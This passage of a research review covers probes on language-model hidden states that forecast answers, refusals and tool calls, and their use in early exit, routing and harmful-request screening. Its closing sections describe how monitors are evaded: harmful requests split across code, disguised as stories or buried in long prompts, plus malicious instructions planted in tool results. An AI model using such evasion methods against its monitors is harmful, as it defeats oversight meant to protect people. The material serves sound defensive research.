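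On the first two tasks, the evidence for an early answer is strong. The models sampled their responses at temperature 0.7, so AUROCs this high mean that almost every answer was settled in advance. The probe also forecast Qwen 2.5 1.5B's mistakes. The model answered only 67 percent of the anachronism questions correctly, so a perfect detector of anachronisms would have forecast its answers with an AUROC of about 0.67, while the probe scored 0.988.

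The results on logical deduction are harder to interpret. The probe had its highest AUROC, 0.878, on Gemma 2 9B, which gained 24 points from reasoning, and its lowest, 0.688, on Gemma 2 2B, which gained nothing. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the probe does worse where the answer takes shape during reasoning. A probe that detects which conclusions are valid would produce this pattern, because after reasoning Gemma 2 9B is right 90 percent of the time and Gemma 2 2B only 62 percent. Such a probe would predict the larger model's answers even if the model had not yet reached them.

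Misleading reasoning can change an answer that was predictable in advance. On anachronisms, each model gave up its correct answer in 52 to 78 percent of cases, although the probe could forecast those answers almost perfectly. Cox and colleagues describe the answer as one that the model forms early but can abandon. Because GPT-5 wrote the misleading text, the result doesn't show that models often abandon early answers when they write their own reasoning.

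### Steering the answer

To test whether the probe's direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the hidden states as the model generated its reply. At one layer, they changed the state h at every token after the prompt to

h′ = h + αw

A positive α pushes toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". The researchers increased the strength of the push up to 20 and counted how many correct answers flipped. As a control, they pushed other examples along random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to w.

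Steering along w flipped more answers than random pushes did for every model and task. The gap was widest for the two largest models, which were less affected by random pushes. The flip rate under random pushes generally leveled off at about 50 percent, as one would expect if the model no longer used the question and chose between two options at random.

The control shows that w is related to the answer, but not that steering edited a decision made before the reasoning. Steering that only makes the model more likely to write "no" would flip up to 100 percent of its "yes" answers and easily beat a random direction. The researchers also added the vector at the tokens where the model states its answer, and they acknowledge that some of the effect may come from there. They did not change the state at the colon, which the probe reads.

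Cox and colleagues argue from the content of the steered reasoning that steering has a deeper effect. In one example, the reasoning supported the new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other examples contained correct reasoning followed by a contradiction, such as identifying limes as the cheapest fruit and then calling that same statement implausible. They take the invented facts as evidence that the model can still reason, and the contradictions as evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

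One would also expect the contradictions from a push on the final answer tokens. Many steered replies were also incoherent. A language model judged 200 steered replies in a check of how consistent its judgments were. By its labels, the steered model invented a fact and drew a conclusion that followed from it in 47 replies, and reasoned from true statements to a conclusion that did not follow in 40. In 108, the facts were false and the conclusion did not follow from them, which looks more like damaged reasoning than like a model defending a decision.

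Steering GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, flipped a negligible number of answers compared with the random control. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 on anachronisms but considerably lower on the other tasks. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out their answers mostly within the chain of thought. That would also fit the finding that, on some problems, forecasts of GPT-OSS-20B's success were weaker at higher reasoning effort. But the steering method may not work on this model. *Therefore I am. I Think* left the model out of its steering tests because its architecture, which sends each token through only some of its components, needs a different technique.

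### Tool calls

*Therefore I am. I Think* studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to either call an external tool or respond without one. Probes on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token predicted this choice with an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations.

Part of what the probes predict is probably visible in the prompt. Each prompt lists the available tools, and that list can be empty. The other benchmark mixes simple requests with requests that none of the listed tools can serve. A classifier that only checks whether a suitable tool exists could therefore predict many of the choices, and the study doesn't compare its probes with a text-only baseline.

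The AUROC dropped sharply about 5 percent of the way through the reasoning and rose to nearly 1 by the end. The researchers trained a separate probe for each position, so the drop does not come from applying a probe to positions it wasn't trained on. They suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty. But an early token may not represent the choice, so the drop doesn't show that the models had become undecided.

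The forecasts before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80 percent of the time. The later forecast was almost always right, so when the two disagreed, either the early probe was wrong or the model changed its choice while reasoning. Ten rollouts of each of these prompts would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model makes the same choice every time, the probe was wrong, and if its choices vary, the prompt had not determined the choice.

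To steer the models, the researchers computed the difference between the mean hidden states at the end of the prompt for prompts with and without a tool call. They added a multiple of this vector during both prefill and decoding, and tested 100 examples for each model, benchmark and direction. The abstract reports that steering flipped 7 to 79 percent of choices. The table shows the share flipped at the highest steering strength.

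| Model and benchmark | Reasoning | Call to no call (%) | No call to call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | On | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Off | 18 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | On | 26 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Off | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | On | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | On | 58 | 79 |

A vector taken from an unrelated true/false task with states of similar size flipped none of the choices, so the effect is specific to the tool-call direction.

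Steering worked better on Qwen3-4B when the model reasoned first, by a factor of two or more on When2Call. If the vector only edited a decision that was complete at the end of the prompt, turning reasoning off should not weaken steering that much. One explanation is that the vector acts on hundreds of reasoning tokens, and each moves the text a little further toward the new choice. Turning reasoning off also changes the prompt, which could account for some of the difference, but the result suggests that the generated text helps determine the choice.

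Two language models then compared the steered replies with the originals. Where steering produced a new tool call and both judges agreed on a description, the model had invented support for the call in 108 of 161 cases and dismissed an obstacle it had acknowledged in another 48. In one example, the user asks for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play music, but when steered, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Where steering instead stopped a tool call, the model wavered or deliberated at much greater length in 61 of the 88 cases on which the judges agreed.

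The researchers interpret the invented support as rationalization of a choice that steering had already imposed. But the same transcripts would appear if the reasoning led to the choice. Steering toward tool calls at every token could make the model more likely to write sentences that favor a call, and those sentences could then lead it to make one. Because the vector is present throughout the reasoning, the transcripts can't show whether the choice or the reasoning came first.

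### Changing the prompt-final state alone

Isolating the effect of the prompt-final state requires changing it once, during prefill, and then letting the model generate normally. Kazei did this with refusals, using Qwen3-1.7B and greedy decoding. The table shows the results for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and 30 that it had refused. The size of each push to the hidden state is given relative to the state's average length.

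| Push along the refusal direction | Wrong answers: replies that open like a refusal (%) | Wrong answers: replies that refuse (%) | Refusals: replies that still refuse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× away from refusal | 0 | 10 | 17 |
| 0.3× away from refusal | 3 | 0 | 40 |
| None | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.3× toward refusal | 50 | 13 | 100 |
| 0.9× toward refusal | 97 | 30 | 100 |

The hidden state at the end of the prompt clearly affects the outcome. Pushing it away from refusal turned most refusals into confident wrong answers. At the smaller dose, pushing it the same distance in random directions left 29 or 30 of the 30 refusals in place.

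Steering the model's hidden states toward refusal mostly changed only the opening words of its reply. When asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, the model first named the wrong person. After steering, it opened with "As of 2024", as its refusals often do, and then named a different wrong person. Kazei also forced the reply to begin with "As" without steering. This produced refusals on 37 percent of the wrongly answered questions, about the same as the 30 percent from steering. Forcing "No" produced refusals on 27 percent.

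Kazei takes the match as a sign that the whole effect passes through the first token. The architecture guarantees this in Kazei's experiment, which changed the state after the last of the model's 28 layers, where no later token attends to it. The change can only affect the choice of the first token, after which the model continues exactly as if someone had typed that token. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises a similar objection to its own experiment, which swapped the states just before a model mentions a candidate answer. Such a state must contain what the model needs to produce the next token, so a successful swap is largely expected.

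After the forced opening, the model still went on to answer about two thirds of the wrongly answered questions, so the opening did not settle the outcome. On the questions it would have refused, replacing the opening usually removed the refusal. In those cases, the first word strongly affected the rest of the reply, which contradicts the claim that the text makes no difference.

In Gemma 2 2B, Kazei made the change at layer 19, where later tokens can attend to the altered state. Shifting the state by 0.3 and 0.9 times its length turned 30 and 40 percent of wrong answers into refusals, respectively, compared with 3 to 20 percent for two random directions. Shifts of the same sizes in the opposite direction left 26 to 30 of the 30 refusals intact. Gemma may therefore store the information that leads it to refuse in other places besides this state.

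The same method failed for correctness. Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's prompt-final state at layer 18 along the direction that best forecast correct answers. The strongest push toward "correct" corrected about 17 percent of the wrong answers, and the strongest push toward "incorrect" corrected the same share. Most of these changes came from a few questions on which the model was already close to the right answer. A probe on this state can forecast correctness, but moving the state along the probe's direction doesn't supply the missing fact.

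Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did find a change to the prompt-final state that produced correct answers. They used LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks, and followed three steps for each question:

1. Have the model reason in writing, and store the hidden state of each reasoning token at a late layer.
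2. Give the model a prompt that asks for the answer only. Replace its prompt-final state with each stored state in turn, and check whether the model now answers correctly.
3. Average the stored states that worked and the stored states that failed. Subtract half of the failed average from the working average, and rotate the prompt-final state to point in the resulting direction.

Changing this one state can change whether an answer is correct. The rotation raised average accuracy from 46 to 85 percent for LLaMA and from 52 to 86 percent for Qwen, higher than the 69 and 77 percent the models reached by reasoning in writing. Rotating the state toward the failed average instead lowered accuracy to 9 and 16 percent.

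This doesn't mean the model had the answer at the end of the prompt. The useful states came from tokens that the model wrote later, and the researchers selected them by checking against the correct answer. A single direction averaged over a task's questions left accuracy at 46 and 50 percent, about where it started. A model trained to predict each question's direction from the prompt also failed to improve accuracy. The state at the end of the prompt can carry an answer that reasoning has produced, but these results are not evidence that it usually contains one before the model reasons.

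### Letting the model reason again

The other way to test pre-commitment is to keep the prompt fixed and vary the generated text. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, did this for refusals, with four reasoning models and 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. They sampled five chains of thought for each request and five final responses for each chain of thought. A grader scored every response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

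All 25 responses to a request share the same prompt-final state. If the prompt alone settled whether the model refuses, the five chains of thought should lead to similar scores. If the reasoning matters, scores should vary between chains but be similar within each chain. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the standard deviation of all the scores for a request with the average standard deviation within a chain.

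Fixing the chain of thought reduced the variation between refusal and compliance for a significant share of requests in all four models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003, so the outcome was nearly certain once the reasoning was complete. Some requests had a standard deviation near 0.5 overall but near zero within each chain, which means some chains led to refusal every time and others to compliance every time.

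Small samples can't explain this drop. If the reasoning made no difference and the model complied half the time at random, the expected standard deviation would fall only from about 0.49 over 25 responses to 0.43 over five, but the observed one fell from 0.5 to almost nothing.

On other requests, the models refused in every response. The decision to refuse may have been settled by the end of the prompt, which would explain the consistency, but Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model could also reach the same decision through its reasoning each time.

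To find where in the reasoning the outcome is determined, the researchers cut each chain after successive sentences and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. They used 32 requests per model, chosen because the reasoning clearly determined the outcome, so the results don't show how common such requests are. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, much of the variation in outcomes disappeared after the first few sentences, and in many cases after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually over the whole chain.

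The first sentence of a model's reasoning could determine whether it complied. For a request about identity theft, the researchers started the DeepSeek model's reasoning with slightly different sentences and sampled 15 completions of each. When the sentence described the model as trying to figure out how someone might commit the crime, the average compliance score was 0.98. When it described someone asking the model how to commit the crime, the score was 0.00. A probe at the end of the prompt would have given the same forecast in both cases, because the prompt was identical. Similarly, Kortukov and colleagues found that compliance differed between replies that opened with "Okay" and "Alright".

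For answers to questions, researchers often stop the reasoning early and force an answer. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) defines

c(t) = P(the answer forced after t reasoning tokens matches the final answer)

and estimates it from five forced answers at every 30th token. If c(0) is near 1, the model would give its final answer without reasoning, which is close to Cox and colleagues' test with the ellipsis. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) adds that an answer can be available at one point and lost at the next, so it counts an answer as stable only if it stays correct at every later point.

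Forced answers and resampling measure different things. For example, a model might always get a long multiplication right by working through the steps. Resampling from the end of the prompt then gives the right answer every time, so the outcome is settled before the model writes anything. But if the model is forced to answer at that point, it gets the answer wrong, because the outcome depends on the steps it writes.

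Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of each possible answer after each reasoning step in several families of reasoning models. The models typically moved from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with a negligible loss of performance. On these tasks, much of the later text makes no difference to the answer, but the answer usually becomes stable only after the reasoning has begun.

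### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test would cross the two kinds of intervention. Suppose a reasoning model refuses one request in 90 percent of rollouts and usually accepts a closely matched one. A researcher copies the prompt-final state at a middle layer from the accepted request into the refused one, once, before generation, and the refusal rate falls to 30 percent. The researcher then runs the refused request with and without the copied state, each time forcing the model to use reasoning text from the other condition and letting it write only the final response. The table shows the refusal rates that two simple accounts predict.

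| Prompt-final state | Reasoning text | Refusals if the effect runs through the text (%) | Refusals if the state settles the outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Written freely | 90 | 90 |
| Replaced | Written freely | 30 | 30 |
| Replaced | Taken from the original runs | 90 | 30 |
| Original | Taken from the runs with the replaced state | 30 | 90 |

Only the last two rows distinguish the accounts. Steering at every token, as in the two studies of yes/no answers and tool calls, roughly matches the second row but also changes all the later states.

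No published experiment appears to have run the whole design on a reasoning model. Kazei changed only the prompt-final state, as did Mehrafarin and Konstas, but their models answered without a chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues varied the reasoning but left the state alone. Cox and colleagues came closest to the last row by keeping the original prompt and inserting misleading reasoning. The model's answer usually followed that reasoning on anachronisms but usually did not on social judgments, so whether the outcome is already decided may depend on the task, even within one model.

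If replacing the state changed nothing, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model might still have determined the outcome during prefill and stored it at other tokens, which the reply's tokens can attend to directly. Ma and Rui's patches on rhymes failed in this way in two of the three large models. To check for this, a researcher could also replace the states at the other template tokens and at the end of the request, adding positions until the outcome changes, though replacing every state in the prompt would be no different from sending another prompt.

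## Using the forecast to stop, abstain, route and screen

A forecast can be useful even if the model hasn't settled the outcome by the end of the prompt, as long as the forecast is right often enough to act on. A system can return the forecast instead of generating a reply, decline a question or look something up, send the prompt to another model, or pass a suspicious request to a stricter check. Each use needs a rule that turns the probe's score into an action, and the best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

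### Returning the forecast instead of the reply

Ashok and May had Llama 3.1 8B classify texts from 27 datasets by writing an explanation and then a label. The datasets covered multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topics, toxicity and fact checking. A probe forecast the label from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. When the probe's confidence passed a threshold, set by the same 90 percent rule as for refusals, the system returned the forecast label without generating any text.

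The threshold determines coverage, which determines most of the saving. If a model would write 100 tokens for each of 1,000 prompts, 65 percent coverage saves 65,000 of the 100,000 tokens. Raising the threshold makes the forecasts more accurate but reduces the saving. The percentage of tokens saved will be lower than the coverage if the replies to the covered prompts would have been shorter than average. This is likely, because the probes were less confident on prompts that led to long outputs.

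Ashok and May's system cut the number of passes through the model by 65 percent on average and by 4.7 percent on the dataset where it helped least. Accuracy rose by 0.46 percentage points on average, and the largest loss was 1.34 points.

Accuracy didn't suffer even though up to a tenth of the forecasts could be wrong, because Ashok and May found that the model was usually less accurate on the prompts where the probe misjudged its answer. In the example, if 90 percent of the 650 early answers match what the model would have written, 65 don't. When there are only two possible labels, either the early answer or the model's own answer must be right in each of these 65 cases. If the model would have been right in about half of them, the system gains about as many correct answers as it loses.

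The threshold was less reliable on unfamiliar data. When Ashok and May trained the probe and set the threshold on other datasets for the same task, the system skipped more computation (81 percent) but lost 2.3 points of accuracy on average. This suggests the probe was overconfident on new questions.

The saving is also measured against a model that always writes an explanation. Skipping most explanations didn't lower average accuracy, so asking the model for only a label might have saved much of the same computation without a probe. The method works only when the possible outcomes form a short list, because a probe picks from set labels such as "positive" or "option B" and can't produce open-ended text.

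A probe can also let a system skip a check and still generate the reply. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) studied models that sample at high temperatures, which makes output more varied but refusals less reliable. At temperature 2, seven models kept an average of 91.9 percent of the refusals they gave under greedy decoding. The researchers' system generates a few tokens greedily and compares them with known refusal openings. If they match, it continues greedily and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards them and samples normally. This preserved 98.3 percent of refusals and added 2.2 to 4.3 percent to the median response time for prompts the models didn't refuse.

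In a second version, a probe on the last prompt token estimates the chance of a refusal. If the estimate is below a lower threshold, the system samples immediately. If it is above an upper threshold, the system returns the greedy response. The system runs the check only when the estimate falls between the two. The researchers set the lower threshold so that at most 0.5 percent of the refusals in their calibration data would skip the check. This version added at most 0.5 percent to the response time.

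The probes predicted greedy refusals with AUROCs of 0.992 to 0.996, but the test prompts mixed harmful and harmless requests, so a probe that only detected harmful requests would also have scored well. The method preserves only the refusals that a model would give under greedy decoding, so it offers no protection against harmful requests that the model would comply with.

### Declining to answer or looking something up

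Suppose a correct answer is worth V, a wrong one costs W, and declining to answer is worth nothing. If the probability of a correct answer is p, answering is worth pV − (1 − p)W on average, so the system should answer when

p > W / (V + W)

If a wrong answer costs four times what a correct one is worth, the system should answer only when p is above 0.8. The same reasoning applies to looking something up. If a search costs r and raises the probability of a correct answer from p to p′, it is worthwhile when

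(p′ − p)(V + W) > r

If V is 1 cent, W is 4 cents and a search costs half a cent, searching is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. A low p is therefore not enough reason to search. The system also needs to estimate whether documents would help, and they may do little for a question that the model gets wrong through faulty arithmetic.

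Both rules need accurate probabilities, not just a good ranking. If a probe gives 0.9 for questions that the model gets right only 70 percent of the time, a system with a threshold of 0.8 will answer all of them and lose value on average.

Researchers have proposed this use more often than they have measured it. *Detection Without Correction* proposes using a probe to trigger a document search before generation, or to block answers to medical, legal and financial questions. But it describes the probe's role as narrow, because in the tested models with more than 410 million parameters, output confidence detected errors at least as well as the probe. It recommends combining the two. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) bases the decision to search on a draft instead of the prompt-final state. The model writes the start of an answer without documents, and the system searches if the draft's uncertainty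 exceeds a threshold. The system decides only once, because checking again during generation led to many more searches and longer delays with little improvement in the answers.

*IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) studies routing, but its results also apply to abstention. It adds a special token after the prompt and trains a classifier on that token's hidden state to predict whether Qwen3-8B will answer correctly. A small set of extra weights changes the computation at that token only, and the reply can't attend to the token, so the model's output stays the same. If the predicted probability of a correct answer is below a threshold, the system sends the prompt to a larger model.

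They define reliability as the share of prompts that don't end in a wrong answer from the small model:

reliability = 1 − P(the small model answers, and the answer is wrong)

This evaluation treats the large model as always right, so prompts sent to it never count as errors. Declined questions would not count as wrong answers either, so the results also show how many questions a system would have to decline. On a mixture of general knowledge and grade-school math questions, IntroLM needed to send up to 50 percent fewer prompts to the large model than a text classifier did for the same reliability, and 30 percent fewer on average. On HotpotQA, the average reduction was 41 percent.

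Most of IntroLM's advantage in prediction comes from the ordinary hidden state. The table shows AUROCs for predicting whether Qwen3-8B will answer correctly.

| Predictor | General questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (DeBERTa-v3-large) | 0.758 | 0.718 |
| Classifier on the last prompt token | 0.871 | 0.810 |
| IntroLM's added token | 0.891 | 0.863 |

The text classifier is a weak baseline on HotpotQA. The researchers note that classifiers of this kind can process only 512 tokens, while the HotpotQA prompts average about 1,500.

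### Choosing which model should answer

A router picks a model for each prompt. If V is the value of a correct answer, p a model's probability of giving one and c the cost of running it, the router should

choose the model with the largest V · p − c

Suppose a correct answer is worth $0.01, a cheap model costs $0.0002 per prompt and a strong one costs $0.0040. On a prompt where the cheap model has a 60 percent chance of success and the strong one 85 percent, the expected value after cost is $0.0060 − $0.0002 = $0.0058 for the cheap model and $0.0085 − $0.0040 = $0.0045 for the strong one, so the cheap model is the better choice. On a harder prompt, where the chances are 30 and 70 percent, the values are $0.0028 and $0.0030, so the strong model is better.

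The strong model costs $0.0038 more, which is 38 percent of the value of a correct answer, so it is the better choice only if it raises the chance of success by more than 38 points. The forecast gain is 25 points on the first prompt and 40 on the second, so only the second prompt should go to the strong model. If the forecast for the second prompt were off by three points, the router could pick the wrong model, but the mistake would cost very little. If a correct answer were worth $0.10, a gain of more than 3.8 points would be enough, and the strong model would be the better choice for both prompts.

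Lugoloobi and colleagues used an equivalent rule, p − λc, where a larger λ puts more weight on cost. Their router chose among a Qwen math model, a DeepSeek reasoning model, and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort settings. A separate probe for each option predicted whether the majority of five attempts would be correct. The table shows results on the 5,000 MATH test problems.

| Strategy | Problems solved (%) | Cost ($) |
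|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6 | 4.00 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4 | 11.78 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0 | 40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.0 | 28.37 |
| Router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7 | 10.35 |
| Router, λ = 0.8 | 89.4 | 5.98 |
| Router with perfect forecasts | 95.7 | 6.37 |

The paper's main claim is that routing matches the best single model at up to 70 percent lower cost. With λ at 0.1, the router solved 92.1 percent of the problems for $12.56, including the cost of running the prompt through every candidate. That is 69 percent less than GPT-OSS-20B cost at high effort. High effort is a poor baseline, though, because the same model at medium effort solves almost as many problems for less than a third of the cost. Compared with medium effort, the router with λ at 0.2 was 12 percent cheaper and solved 0.3 percentage points more of the problems. A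 simpler system used the math model when its predicted chance of success was at least 0.6, and GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort otherwise. It matched the accuracy of medium effort at 17 percent lower cost.

Routing helps only if different prompts suit different models. On GSM8K, always using the Qwen math model solved 94.5 percent of the problems for $0.43, and the router cost $0.47 to match it. On AIME 2025, the router matched the accuracy of high reasoning effort for about a third less money, but the benchmark has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points of accuracy. The router also depends on its probes, which did worse at higher reasoning effort on some problem sets.

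### Predicting the length of the reply

Lugoloobi and colleagues gave each model a fixed average cost, but a reasoning model's cost depends heavily on how much it writes. On LiveCodeBench, the longest tenth of a model's replies were at least 11 times as long as the shortest tenth, and for one model at least 121 times. In the worked example, if the strong model would answer the first prompt briefly, for $0.0010 instead of $0.0040, it would be worth $0.0075, and the router should pick it over the cheap model.

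Milios and Pal (2026), in *Scout Before You Route*, predicted the length of each reply as well as the chance of success. They ran each prompt through a frozen 4-billion-parameter model, the scout, which generated nothing. For each candidate model, one linear probe on the scout's hidden states predicted success and another predicted the length of the reply. The predicted cost is then

cost = input price × prompt tokens + output price × predicted reply tokens

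The candidates were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two sizes of GPT-OSS, both at two effort settings. Milios and Pal compared their router with a baseline that used the same success forecasts but assumed that every reply had the model's median length, as the router by Varshney and colleagues does. The table shows how much less each method spent than this baseline at the same accuracy. The upper limit is the savings when the actual length of each reply is known.

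| Dataset | Saving with predicted lengths (%) | 95% interval | Saving with actual lengths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 33.0 | 14.6 to 45.7 | 60.6 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 31.5 | 23.9 to 37.7 | 51.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 27.8 | 13.9 to 35.6 | 40.1 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed reasoning) | 23.5 | 9.4 to 35.2 | 38.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 23.4 | 17.1 to 29.0 | 58.0 |
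| APPS (code) | 16.8 | 4.2 to 30.4 | 34.4 |
| AIME 1983–2024 (math) | 14.9 | 10.8 to 20.1 | 29.2 |
| CodeContests (code) | 9.4 | 0.4 to 19.8 | 35.8 |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 0.4 | −9.5 to 9.1 | 10.0 |

The method saved 9 to 33 percent on eight of the nine datasets. On BigCodeBench there was little to save, because the solutions are short and similar in length. On CodeContests the lengths varied a lot, almost entirely between problems, so in principle a router could predict length from the prompt. But the probes explained only 35 to 52 percent of the variation.

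On math and code, harder problems usually had longer replies, so a router that estimated length from the success forecast alone did nearly as well as one with a separate length probe. On MMLU-Pro, difficulty was only weakly related to length, and the router with the length probe spent 18 percent less than the one without it.

The saving also depended on having a cheap model that could solve many of the problems. Without the small GPT-OSS model at low effort, the saving on LiveCodeBench fell from 27.8 to 6.5 percent. When Milios and Pal applied the whole router to new benchmarks without using any labels from them, it kept most of its saving on four of the seven, but on BIG-Bench Extra Hard it spent 3.4 percent more than the median-length router.

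In practice, someone has to choose V before seeing the test results. Milios and Pal tested this by choosing V on separate problems to reach a target accuracy. The router still spent 20 to 38 percent less than the median-length version on six datasets, but its accuracy fell short of the target by 2.2 to 5.3 points. The router doesn't help when only accuracy matters, because even at its most accurate setting it was 0.2 to 2.7 points less accurate than the best single model on seven datasets.

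The scout can be small. Scouts with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters gave similar savings, and one pass of the 4-billion-parameter scout took 19 to 28 milliseconds on a data-center GPU. With IntroLM, the candidate model itself processes the prompt, so a prompt that stays with that model does not have to be processed again. Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues calculated that, at the same reliability, routing between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with IntroLM would be 15 to 18 percent faster on average than routing with a text classifier, and up to about a third faster. The reliability estimate again assumes that the larger model never makes a mistake.

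### Screening for rare harmful requests

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate detector flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests and 0.1 percent of them are harmful. A probe catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. A stronger check that takes more compute then examines only the flagged requests, confirming 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly confirming 2 percent of the harmless ones.

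| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged by the probe | 900 | 9,990 |
| Confirmed by the second check | 855 | 200 |

Only 900 of the probe's 10,890 flags, about 8 percent, are right. If the service refused every flagged request, it would turn away 9,990 harmless ones. To make even half of its flags right, the probe would need a false-alarm rate below 0.09 percent. Adding the second check, which runs on only 1.1 percent of the traffic, makes 81 percent of the refusals right. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because harmless requests that fool the probe may be more likely to fool the second check too.

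A probe suits the first stage because it adds almost no computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the model it guarded.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both described developing such probes for their own products. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. These probes read only the prompt but use the hidden states of all its tokens, not just the last one. The system allows requests that score below a lower threshold, treats those above an upper threshold as attacks, and sends the rest to a language model to judge. With the language model judging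 about 8 percent of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

The researchers chose thresholds by counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The probe they selected caught 91 percent of short attacks but still flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts. At those rates, if one request in a thousand were an attack, only about 12 percent of flagged requests would be attacks.

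Prompt length was a major difficulty. Some test prompts contained a harmful request inserted into around 900,000 tokens of code. A linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99 percent of these attacks because it averaged its scores over all tokens, and the harmful part hardly affected the average. Probes that used the highest-scoring tokens instead caught every attack, but one of them also flagged 44 percent of long harmless prompts. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3 percent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of the long harmless prompts, but it missed 42 percent of requests disguised as stories.

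Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system, which screens for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads hidden states from Claude throughout the reply, at every token that the model generates. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system runs a separate classifier on the whole exchange and combines the two scores:

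final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real requests without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours of trying to break the system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1 percent added computation for Claude Opus 4.0.

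Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than either alone on recorded jailbreak attempts. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests they make different mistakes. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

### What a check on the prompt misses

A probe that reads only the prompt can't detect anything that arises during the reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe an attack that splits a harmful question into fragments and scatters them through a program. The prompt looks like ordinary code, and the attacker asks the model to put the pieces together and answer in a disguised format. An earlier version of Anthropic's system, which judged the prompt and the reply separately, was vulnerable to this. When the researchers replaced the check on the prompt with one that also followed the reply, serious vulnerabilities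 fell from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. Many of these attacks become recognizable only once the model starts to reassemble the fragments. Both versions used language models as classifiers, not probes, but a probe at the end of the prompt would also miss these attacks if the model had not yet pieced the question together by then.

A model may comply with a harmful request in some replies and refuse it in others, as in the experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues. A probe that runs during the reply can then stop a compliant reply partway, while a check that reads only the prompt has to block every reply or none.

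Forecasting and monitoring also call for different training. If two exchanges share the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, the best forecast at the end of the opening is a 50 percent chance of harm. A monitor that can block the reply at any token should give the opening a lower score, because nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. This lets the probe score the shared opening as harmless and raise its score only when the exchange turns harmful. They also averaged the scores over neighboring tokens, so that a single unusual token can't stop a reply.

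In an AI agent, a prompt-only probe can run again after each tool result, because the model processes the result as new input before it continues. A probe that recognizes a malicious instruction in a web page could therefore catch it before the agent acts on it. The system would still miss harmful steps that arise only while the model writes its reply, unless it also monitors the tokens the model generates.
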